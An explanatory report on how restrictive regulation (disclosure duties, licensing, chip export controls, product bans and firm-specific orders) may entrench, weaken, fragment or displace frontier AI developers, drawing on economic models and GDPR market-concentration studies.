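# How restrictive regulation affects frontier AI developers and the structure of their industry

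## What is being restricted, and how effects are measured

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Training adjusts a model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, using very large amounts of data. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can afford. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that measures the industry, covers five developers: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), Meta Superintelligence Labs, and SpaceXAI (Grok).

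Governments have begun to place restrictive regulation on frontier AI developers, meaning legal rules or orders that forbid, delay, set conditions on or make more expensive the development or sale of a product. Supporters expect such rules to make developers more careful. Some critics expect them to shield the largest firms from competition, and others expect the work to move abroad. These are all causal claims, so testing them means comparing what happens to firms' conduct and the industry under a restriction with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. A developer that publishes its safety tests after a disclosure law takes effect may have planned to publish them anyway, and a leading firm whose market share grows after a licensing law may have been gaining share already.

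### Five types of restriction

- Disclosure and audit duties oblige a developer to reveal information about its models or to let outsiders check them. California's SB 53, a statute of 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks.
- Licensing obliges a developer to obtain approval before it trains or releases a model. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, attacked a proposed US body of this kind in August 2026; Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article, quotes him as saying that it would do "pre-release testing and approval of models".
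- Controls on inputs limit the supply of something developers need. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China.
- Product bans forbid a kind of system whoever makes it. The European Union's AI Act prohibits the sale of systems that infer employees' emotions at work, with exceptions for medical and safety uses.
- Orders against a named firm bind that firm and leave its rivals alone, as the 2026 orders against Anthropic did.

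The types overlap. An audit duty works as a licence if a developer may not release a model until the auditor approves it. Sacks made roughly this complaint about the proposed body. Its backers presented it as self-regulation, while he argued that a body that reports to the government and approves models is a regulatory agency, whatever its name. Sacks opposed the body, but asking who can stop a release, as he did, is a reasonable way to classify an ambiguous rule.

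### What a restriction can do to its targets

Five terms describe most of the possible outcomes. Entrenchment means that a restriction leaves the leading firms, or the targeted group, stronger than they would otherwise be. Weakening means that it leaves the target with less output, support or capacity than it would otherwise have. Fragmentation means that one organisation or market breaks into several smaller or separate ones. Displacement means that the restricted activity moves to another country, firm or legal form. Resilience is the ability of a firm, industry or movement to keep working under a restriction or to recover after it.

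One rule can cause several of these effects at once. Suppose a country has three AI developers that would sell 50, 30 and 20 units a year without any new rule. The government introduces a licence with a fixed compliance cost, meaning every applicant pays the same amount, and the smallest firm moves abroad to avoid it (displacement). Licensing delays also put off some buyers, so the two remaining firms sell 45 and 27 units. The leader sells less than it would have without the rule (weakening), but its market share rises from 50% to 62.5% (entrenchment). If the law also bars domestic customers from buying the departed firm's unlicensed models, it splits one market into two (fragmentation). Whether the departed firm shows resilience depends on how its business does abroad.

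So a critic who says the licence entrenched the leader and a supporter who says it slowed the leader down could both be right about this country. In much of the argument over AI regulation, one side is likewise talking about relative position and the other about absolute output.

### The concentration index

Economists often measure how far a few firms hold a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. Shares of 50, 30 and 20 give

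50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800.

If the smallest firm leaves and its customers divide between the other two in proportion to their size, the shares become 62.5 and 37.5 percent, and the index rises to about 5,313. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. By that measure, the market went from 2.6 equal-sized firms to 1.9.

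The result depends on where the customers go. The index would have reached 5,000 if they had all chosen the second firm, and 5,800 if they had all chosen the leader. It also depends on which sellers the analyst includes in the market, a choice that matters a great deal for AI. The index also doesn't show which firm holds which share. If three firms hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of the market, the index is 3,800 whether they trade places every few months or never move, though the leader is less secure in the first case.

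### Difference-in-differences

The index describes a market and gives no cause for a change in it. To get at causes, researchers often use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a restricted group with the change in an unrestricted one over the same period. Suppose a government bans a party's meetings in some districts and leaves the party alone in others:

| | Support before | Support after | Change |
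|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted districts | 10% | 16% | +6 |
| Other districts | 10% | 13% | +3 |

Support rose by 6 percentage points in the restricted districts and by 3 points where there was no ban, so the estimated effect of the ban is 6 − 3 = 3 points. Looking only at the restricted districts would attribute the full 6 points to the ban.

That estimate is valid only if support would have changed by the same amount in both sets of districts without the ban. Governments rarely choose their targets at random. If the authorities banned meetings where the party was already growing fastest, some or all of the 3 points would have appeared anyway. Researchers therefore check whether support followed similar trends in both groups in the years before the restriction. Similar trends make the estimate more credible, but they cannot prove that the similarity would have continued.

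Displacement causes a different problem. If two regions have ten data centres each, and a restriction in one leads two data centres to move to the other, the counts become 8 and 12. Difference-in-differences then gives an effect of −2 − 2 = −4, which is twice the restricted region's real loss, even though the country as a whole has lost none. The estimate is wrong because the rule also changed the comparison region, which no longer shows what would have happened without the rule.

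The method is hard to apply to AI developers for all these reasons. If a rule binds every frontier developer, only smaller firms are left for comparison, and there is little reason to expect them to grow at the same pace. An order against one firm leaves rivals to compare it with, but those rivals are the firms most likely to pick up its customers. With about five firms in the sample, one successful product launch can outweigh the effect of any law.

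### The industry in late 2026

The broadest counts of the industry come from the OECD's June 2026 brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453, and the OECD's quality-adjusted price index for them fell by nearly 80%.

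The brief also tracks a price-performance frontier, made up of the models that offer the best performance available at their price. The number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and a model typically stays on it for only a few months. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic" and warns that control of chips, data and cloud services could entrench a handful of firms. (Nvidia had about 90% of the market for the main type of AI chip in 2023.) Because a cheap model of middling ability can be on the frontier if nothing better sells at its price, the count of 8 covers competition at all levels of quality and doesn't show how many firms compete at the very top.

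Commentators disagree on that narrower question. In September 2026 Sacks wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic "have a duopoly on frontier intelligence", in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. The claim supported his argument that the two firms could slow down on their own, without new federal rules. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, named the same pair in late November, citing a tie between their best public models on Epoch AI's index of model capability and annualised revenues of $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI. Eight days later Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, named Anthropic and Google instead, because he was looking at future funding. Anthropic's stock-market listing had opened a source of capital that OpenAI lacked, and Google could fund itself.

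Revenue data provide the best support for the duopoly claim. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports an analysis by the news outlet The Information, in which Anthropic and OpenAI take 89% of the annualised revenue of 34 leading AI startups. Even if the two split that share evenly, the concentration index for the group would be about 3,960. But Hwang, a reporter for DigitalToday, points out that the analysis leaves out listed companies such as Google and Microsoft. It therefore cannot settle whether Google is a third dominant company.

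Computing power is spread more evenly. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates give a concentration index of about 2,219 among the five, equivalent to four and a half equal-sized firms. The ranges around the estimates are wide (Google DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million), but no plausible values within them would amount to a duopoly.

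Two estimates of business customers' spending put different companies in the lead, and neither can serve as a neutral baseline for judging a regulation. Pejic cites a report by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that gives Anthropic 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models. A survey of 100 large companies by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, gave OpenAI about 56% of spending on models, according to a summary by The Decoder. Both estimates could be correct, because they cover different customers and different kinds of spending. The two companies' revenues are not directly comparable either. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*, Anthropic books all sales made through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI subtracts the partners' cut.

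Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, doubt that the number of frontier developers matters so much. They accept that there are only three, "maybe three and a half". But they argue that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, while training one just as good six months later is cheap, so followers keep turning each advance into a commodity. On capability, measurements of the gap roughly support them. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. On its index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

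Followers have earned much less money. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Brookings, the Washington research institute, calls Meta, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the open-source developers "not significant players". That judgement may not last for Meta. *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026) described Muse Wonder, which Meta released in October, as the company's first model at the frontier alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

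"Duopoly" therefore describes the revenue of the independent AI companies but little else. The time lags between developers are probably more useful for judging restrictions than the number of developers. A rule that held back only the American leaders for seven months, the average gap, would let Chinese developers catch up if they could keep up their pace with nobody ahead to follow. Goldstein and Salib's account of cheap imitation gives some reason to doubt that they could.

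Leading developers' rankings and sales can also change quickly without regulatory action. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for about a year from March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with models holding it for a median of about seven weeks. Sales have also shifted among some 120,000 companies that buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI through the model marketplace OpenRouter or use their tools. Anthropic's share of the two firms' combined sales to these companies fell from three-quarters at the start of 2026 to about half in September. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* attributes the change to OpenAI's cheaper models and to customers' dislike of the guardrails on one of Anthropic's models. Governments also issued orders against Anthropic that year, so a simple before-and-after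 comparison could easily attribute to those orders a loss that a price war caused.

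## Economic theory: how a rule can help or hurt the firms it binds

Economists describe several ways a restriction can entrench an industry's leading firms and several ways it can weaken them. Each depends on certain conditions, and frontier AI developers meet only some of those conditions.

### Fixed costs and thresholds

The simplest argument that regulation entrenches large firms is that some compliance costs are fixed. Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $20 million a year on audits and reports. That is 0.04% of revenue for a firm that takes in $50 billion and 20% for a firm that takes in $100 million. Many small firms earn less than $20 million a year in profit, so some would close or sell themselves to a larger rival, and some new firms would never start.

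This can happen whatever legislators intended, and even if the rule does some good. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. US drug approval requires so much money and administration that large firms cope far better than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to exit.

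The argument holds only if the cost is fixed. If the law charged by the number of users instead, large firms would pay more and lose much of their advantage. The cost must also be large relative to a competitor's other costs, and at the frontier it probably isn't. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, cite an estimate of over $100 million for training a model on the scale of GPT-4, a 2023 model. A company that can raise that much for one model can find $20 million for auditors. A flat cost of this size is therefore more likely to drive out some smaller developers than to decide which firms lead.

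Legislators can spare small firms with a regulatory threshold, a size below which the rule does not apply. Here is the same $20 million cost with an exemption below $500 million in revenue:

| Annual revenue | Cost without exemption | Cost with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% of revenue | 0 |
| $499 million | 4% | 0 |
| $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The exemption protects the $100 million entrant completely, but it penalises growth past the threshold. A firm with a 10% profit margin before compliance costs earns about $50 million a year just below the threshold and $30 million just above it. Its revenue must reach $700 million before it earns $50 million again. A firm that expects its revenue to level off at $600 million therefore does better to stay below the threshold. It could turn customers away, split into two companies, or sell itself to a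 large developer that already pays for the audits. If many firms sell, the large developers will grow through an exemption that was meant to help small ones.

How much this matters depends on how fast firms grow. At 5% a year, a firm takes about seven years to grow from $500 million to $700 million. A firm that doubles its revenue every year takes about six months, so the threshold would hardly affect it.

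### Stigler's theory of acquired regulation

Fixed costs can favour large firms by accident, but George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and that it is designed and run mainly for their benefit. Economists now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

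Stigler argued that a powerful industry might ask the state for rules instead of cash because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it, while a rule that keeps new firms out protects what the existing ones earn. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and that the federal deposit insurer had used its powers to cut entry into commercial banking by 60%.

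The theory depends on who is organised. An essay in ProMarket (2021) traces this part of it to the economist Mancur Olson, from whose work Stigler concluded that a compact group of producers will organise more successfully than its opponents. The consumers it faces are scattered and know little about the rule. Frontier developers are certainly a compact group, but their customers include some of the world's largest companies, and other organised groups, such as publishers, lobby the same legislators.

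Stigler's own evidence shows how much the other groups matter. In the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railways. Stigler compared the limits across states and found that they were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where rail journeys were longer, which meant that trucks competed less with trains. Truckers faced the strictest limits where they threatened the railways most, and AI developers could likewise be bound by regulation that a rival industry has obtained.

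The largest firms in an industry do not always get the best terms. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries a quota equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market. His theory is therefore consistent with either an exemption for small AI developers or a licence that shuts them out.

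A theory that fits both outcomes is hard to test, which is a reason to treat its boldest claim with caution. A ProMarket retrospective lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. Stigler accepted that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, hurt the industry they govern, but he considered them exceptional. Peltzman still defends Stigler's broader insights but takes a less absolute view.

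### Raising rivals' costs

A leading firm may even welcome a rule that raises its own costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models this with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors, each too small to affect the price. When a rule raises everyone's costs, the small firms cut output, which lets the dominant firm charge more. The dominant firm gains if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its own average cost.

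Suppose the leader sells 60 units at $10 each, with an average cost of $6, and the small firms sell another 40. The leader's profit is 60 × $4 = $240. A new rule adds $3 to the small firms' cost of producing one more unit and $1 to the leader's average cost. If the price rises by $2, the leader earns 60 × $5 = $300. If it rises by only 50 cents, the leader earns $210, less than it did without the rule.

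How far the price rises depends on three quantities: the leader's market share (σ), the percentage by which small firms expand when the price rises by 1% (ε_s), and the percentage by which buyers cut back (ε). For small changes, and with the leader's output held constant,

price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost × (1 − σ)ε_s / [(1 − σ)ε_s + ε].

With σ = 0.6 and ε_s = 2, the price rises by $2 if ε is 0.4 and by 50 cents if ε is 4. The leader therefore needs buyers who can't easily go without the product. It also needs rivals of some size, because raising the costs of a tiny fringe barely moves the price.

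In this model, a small firm produces until the price equals the cost of its last unit. Unlike a rule that adds to the cost of each unit, a flat $20 million fee leaves that cost unchanged, so it helps the leader only if it drives competitors out or discourages new ones from entering.

Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs was a more credible strategy than selling at a loss to bankrupt them, because it is profitable immediately and doesn't require any firm to exit. But the leader has to control the rule. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), which presents a later version of their model, assumes that it does. Even then, they found that a strategy that is profitable for the leader can lower the price or raise the small firms' profits.

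Another problem with using a national AI law against rivals is that foreign developers, and anyone already running a downloaded open-weight model, may escape its costs. If those rivals can expand, the price hardly rises, and the leader has paid for a rule that helps them.

### Why a rule might favour smaller firms

A rule can help small firms by giving them credibility. Buyers often can't judge an AI product before they use it. Qian and colleagues mention DoNotPay, which advertised the "world's first robot lawyer" and falsely claimed that it could replace human legal expertise. Such claims hurt an honest newcomer more than they hurt a famous company.

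Suppose a buyer would pay $100 for a safe model and $40 for an unsafe one but can't tell them apart. The buyer thinks the leader's model is safe with 90% probability and the newcomer's with 50%, so it offers the leader $94 and the newcomer $70. If both models pass an audit that the buyer believes, it offers $100 for each, which is $6 more for the leader and $30 more for the newcomer.

This fails if unsafe models also pass, or if the newcomer can't afford the audit. It matters less for customers that test models themselves, as large businesses can.

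A rule can also burden the leader most because the leader's product is the most dangerous. If a licence applies only to models above a certain capability, the leader must wait for approval while its followers keep selling. A four-month wait would cancel the average lead of closed models over open-weight ones. But followers who catch up in those four months will need the same licence, and by then the leader will have its approval and some experience with the process. The leader's disadvantage lasts only if the threshold keeps rising with the frontier, or if regulators can tell that one firm's models are riskier than another's at the same capability.

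In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) models firms that choose between two technological paths and put too much of their research into the one that is ahead. A restriction on the leading path might therefore move some research to the neglected one. However, Gans found that in "most scenarios" making firms liable for harm afterwards worked better than restricting technologies in advance. He softened "most" to "many" in another version of the paper.

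The most optimistic prediction is that compliance pays for itself. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules push firms into innovations that offset some, or even more than all, of the cost of compliance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article that defends AI safety rules, relies on their claim and on a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato. As Abiri summarises it, the review found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can induce innovation in cleaner technologies. This supports the idea that rules prompt innovation, but doesn't establish that the innovation usually repays its cost.

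One objection to Porter and van der Linde is that a firm shouldn't need a law to make a profitable improvement. Their argument holds only if managers have overlooked the opportunity. Even then, the rule may not help small firms. Suppose a safety rule leads each developer to an improvement that saves 0.1% of revenue. The $50 billion firm saves $50 million, well over its $20 million compliance cost, while the $100 million firm saves $100,000. The rule prompts useful innovation but also entrenches the leader.

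### Racing developers

In a race, a firm may want a rule that burdens every firm equally, whereas in the cases so far the leader has wanted a rule only if its rivals suffer more than it does. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

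Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is xse/μ. The cost is an extra risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway. With n equal teams that cost is x/n. Gain and cost balance at

s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%.

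The model has no regulator, but it is easy to add one to the two-team case. Team A's expected payoffs are then:

| What the teams do | Payoff to team A |
|---|---|
| Both race, at safety 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A alone moves to complete safety | 0.125 |
| A rule holds both at complete safety | 0.50 |
| B obeys the rule and A secretly drops to 0.82 | 0.54 |

Team A halves its payoff by slowing down alone and doubles it if a rule slows both teams. A developer can therefore sincerely ask for a law that makes everyone slow down, even if it would never do so alone. This is one answer to Sacks's argument that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down without new federal rules. A voluntary pact between them would be weak because, as the last row shows, each side gains by cheating. The pact would hold only if the expected penalty were large enough to deter cheating.

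A developer that calls for regulation might be trying to escape a race or to raise its rivals' costs. The rule it asks for is some evidence of its motive. If it wants to escape the race, it should be willing to accept a rule that burdens it as much as anyone, but handicapping its rivals requires a rule that costs them more than it costs the developer.

Two of the model's results are in tension with common policy aims. First, fewer teams usually mean less danger, so a rule that pushed developers out of the race could make it safer while entrenching those that remained. Second, the danger grows when teams know each other's capabilities. In the two-team example, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from one half to two thirds, because a team with a close competitor behind it takes more risks. This result counts against publishing each developer's capabilities, but not against publishing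 its safety precautions, which the model treats separately.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed a single race with a single winner. In practice, the lead in measured capability changes hands so often that a developer pausing today mostly gives up a temporary lead. The pressure to cut safety should therefore be weaker than in their model, unless developers believe that one of these leads will become permanent.

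### When delay is worth its cost

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how fast industries should adopt a technology such as AI, whereas Armstrong and colleagues model the teams that build it. In the model, a new technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous, and some of the industries that have adopted it can't switch back if disaster comes. Each year without a disaster lowers society's belief that one is coming. With the paper's starting values, that belief falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years. The model therefore implies that industries should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the least dangerous.

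Their most surprising result is that faster growth in a technology can make slower adoption optimal. A short delay forfeits only the benefits of that period, whereas an irreversible disaster does damage that keeps growing with the technology. At their discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that starts at $1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of $71 if growth is 2.6% a year, and $500 if it is 3.8%. In their illustration, full adoption optimally takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 years at the higher one. The result requires large damages; in industries where a disaster would cost less than the technology produces, faster growth should speed up adoption.

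In this model, private firms adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. The ideal remedy is a tax on each industry equal to the expected harm that its firms ignore, but setting it requires regulators to know a great deal. A cruder policy bars only the most dangerous industries from adopting the technology until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some version of this policy beats doing nothing whenever firms in every industry ignore part of the harm.

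The case for delay depends heavily on the assumption that society learns about the danger by waiting, at the same speed however many industries use the technology. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) instead assumed learning by doing, in which harms come to light through use. This generally favours faster adoption, because wider use reveals problems sooner. Each assumption fits some AI risks. A laboratory can test whether a model helps to plan a cyberattack before anyone sells it, but the effects of chatbots on teenagers' friendships will show up only with use.

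Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that no tax can get every developer to make the right choice, because developers disagree about how risky their systems are and a regulator can't see what each of them believes. The paper proposes a two-stage policy instead. The regulator first decides whether to release a system at once or test it on a limited scale, and then uses the test results to approve or withdraw it. In their model this policy achieves the best outcome for society. In practice it is a form of licensing, and it would bring back the fixed costs and delays that can favour established firms.

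Acemoglu and Lensman's model can't show whether it would. Each industry in it has one representative firm, so no firm can gain or lose market share. They leave market structure to future work.

### Supply chains and paper compliance

Two recent models add features of the AI business that the older theories lack. In the one by Qian and colleagues, a single company supplies an AI model to two firms, which adapt it with their own data and sell competing products, such as legal assistants. The supplier first sets its prices for adapting and running the AI model. The firms then decide how much data to use, which determines the quality of their products, and finally set their own prices.

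In this setting, policies that increase price competition between the two firms lower prices, which reduces the reward for quality, so the firms adapt the model less. These policies benefit consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Policies that increase competition on quality, such as a ban on misleading claims about AI products, always benefit consumers. They also raise the supplier's profit and lower the two firms' profits, because the firms spend more on adapting the model to keep up with each other.

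So a rule aimed at the sellers of AI applications could strengthen the model developer that supplies them. That result depends on having only one supplier. If application firms can switch between several developers, competition should pass some of the gain back to them.

In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) asked whether a rule changes the conduct of the firm it binds. In their model, a vendor sells an AI system to a business and chooses how easily outsiders can check the system and how much to do about the harm it might cause. The business buys only if the system meets a minimum standard for how easily it can be checked. The vendor pays a penalty only if harm occurs and someone has evidence of it.

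The vendor is only as open as the minimum requires, because more openness would cost money and make a penalty more likely. It reduces harm only as far as the risk of penalties justifies. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance when it falls short of what is best for society. Proxy compliance gets worse when customers can't easily change vendors, because they have less reason to look for problems.

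In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the system causes harm with 60% probability if the vendor does nothing. If the customer is locked in, the vendor's efforts reduce this to 37%. Making it easier to switch lowers it to 27%, and strong independent audits lower it to zero, however locked in the customer is. They chose these numbers for illustration, so the ranking of the policies is more informative than the percentages. They also warn that an audit counts only if the auditors are truly independent and have real access, because auditors and vendors can share an interest in appearing rigorous.

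Their model has only one vendor, so it doesn't directly cover competition. Combined with the fixed-cost argument, though, it suggests that a rule producing only paperwork could push small developers out while large ones behave much as before, because paperwork costs about the same for a small firm as for a large one.

### The size and sign of the net effect

Most real rules would trigger several of these mechanisms at once, and the models don't show which would have the largest effect. Suppose the $100 million firm from the earlier example sells at $70 to buyers who doubt its safety, and would sell the same amount at a higher price if an audit reassured them. If buyers fully believe the audit, the firm can charge $100. Its revenue rises by about $43 million, leaving it $23 million better off after the $20 million compliance cost. If the audit removes only a third of their doubts, the price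 rises to $80 and revenue by about $14 million, so the firm loses $6 million. Whether the law helps or hurts this firm depends on how much buyers trust the auditors, which no theory can determine.

Economists also can't simply combine these models, because each assumes a different market. Salop and Scheffman's has one dominant firm, Armstrong and colleagues' has identical rivals in a race, and Burnat and Davidson's has a single vendor. None of them describes the frontier AI industry, which has a handful of large developers and many followers that imitate them cheaply, some of them beyond the reach of any one government.

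## Statistical studies of competition after new rules

In theory, a rule can either help or hurt an industry's leading firms, so economists have measured what happened after particular rules took effect. The most detailed evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It limits how firms collect and share personal data and covers any firm that targets EU residents, wherever it is based. Regulators could enforce it from 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue.

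### Websites and their suppliers

Most websites rely on outside technology vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors or host videos. When a page loads, the visitor's browser contacts each vendor's servers, so a researcher can see which vendors a site uses. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 websites from just before the GDPR deadline until December 2018. They drew the sample from the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, in the United States, in Canada and worldwide. Their software opened each home page 14 times over the period, appearing as a user in France.

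One week after the deadline, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down about 15% from 14.5. Three-quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline, although the EU had passed the law two years earlier. Sites kept large vendors more often than small ones, so the concentration index rose by 17%, from 146 to 171, which is equivalent to going from 68 equal-sized vendors to 58. These figures treat advertising, video hosting and visitor counting as one market, which makes it look very competitive even after the rise. Among vendors that measure audiences, where Google Analytics dominates, the index rose from 4,116 to 4,355.

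The index rose because Google and Facebook lost a smaller percentage of their customers than other vendors did. If every vendor had lost the same percentage, the index would not have changed. Google's share of all links between sites and vendors rose from 28.8% to 31.9%, and Facebook's from 3.4% to 3.6%. Without these two companies, the index would have fallen by 6%. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's in 98.9% of cases.

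Both companies still lost customers, with Google Analytics falling from 78% of the sites to 72% and Facebook from 50% to 45%. Measured by the number of websites using them, the GDPR both weakened and entrenched Google and Facebook. Their revenue may not have suffered, however. Johnson and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal analysis of company filings suggesting that both firms' revenues grew faster than Europe's digital advertising market in 2018.

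User consent does not seem to explain the rise in the index, which was 25 points both among sites that used a consent tool and among sites that did not. Economists had expected privacy laws to favour large firms because users more readily give consent to names they know. Fixed compliance costs don't explain much of the rise either, because few vendors went out of business. The largest one to vanish completely from mainly European sites had served only 101 of them.

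Johnson and colleagues suggest that the websites chose to keep the large vendors because these had better products, or because they complied better with the law and so reduced the site's own legal risk. If legal risk was the reason, a small vendor could lose business because its customers were worried about fines, even if it spent nothing on compliance.

The EU bases its fines on worldwide revenue, which may also have affected which sites cut the most vendors. Sites with a small share of European users dropped about twice as many vendors as sites with a large share. A site that earns 5% of its revenue in the EU risks a fine worth 80% of that European revenue, while a site that earns all its revenue there risks 4%. Johnson and colleagues found only 42 sites in their sample that blocked European users instead, which would be a kind of displacement.

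### Why the effect faded

By the end of 2018 the average site used as many vendors as before the GDPR, and the overall concentration index was within 1% of its old level. Advertising was the main exception. The changes in the four largest categories, compared with the days before the deadline, were:

| Category | Vendors per site, after 1 week | Vendors per site, after 27 weeks | Concentration, after 1 week | Concentration, after 27 weeks |
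|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | −24.1% | −6.3% | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | +5.0% | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | −1.6% | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | −3.2% | +3.8% | −3.6% |

The 17% rise therefore describes only one week in 2018, and critics of the GDPR who quote it alone leave out the later recovery. But the recovery doesn't prove that the law had no lasting effect, because nobody knows how the market would have developed without it. Vendor use had grown by 6% in the year before the deadline. At that pace, the average site would have had about 15 vendors by December, slightly more than it actually had.

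Johnson and colleagues had no good comparison group for estimating the GDPR's effect. American sites also had to obey the GDPR when they served Europeans, and some sites changed what they showed to everyone, so a difference-in-differences estimate would have compared one affected group with another. The main evidence for a causal effect is how suddenly vendor use fell, which is strong evidence of an effect in late May but much weaker evidence of one in December.

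Three possible causes leave most of the rebound unexplained. Sites that adopted consent tools and then felt free to add vendors account for only 1.4% of it, and vendors that left the market and came back account for about 2%. Ordinary growth of 6% a year would explain about a fifth.

Weak enforcement is a plausible explanation. Regulators criticised the industry's practices repeatedly but did not fine anyone in it until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Websites may have cut vendors because they expected penalties, then added vendors once none came. Consistent with this, vendor use fell and concentration rose around autumn 2020, when the industry revised its standard for handling consent, and again around spring 2021, when the French regulator set a new enforcement deadline.

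By December, sites had restored only a third of the links they had dropped, and most of the growth came from links to vendors they had not used before. This fits less well with the idea that sites had merely relaxed, since they might then have gone back to their old vendors. Vendors may have improved their services, or sites' needs may have changed, but Johnson and colleagues could not observe either directly.

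A lasting effect would be most likely in advertising, because it depends heavily on personal data and regulators watched it most closely. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the peer-reviewed version that *Management Science* published in 2023, reports the same 15% and 17% changes and the same persistence in advertising.

### Apps that left and apps that never arrived

A rule can also reduce competition by discouraging new products, which a study of existing websites and vendors could easily miss. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. The store shrank by about a third between late 2017 and the end of 2018, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by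 47%.

The apps that left had accounted for only about 3% of use, so few people would have missed them. The fall in new apps could matter far more, because developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed. Higher costs therefore deter some apps that would have succeeded, as well as likely failures. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues used a model of how users substitute one app for another to estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%.

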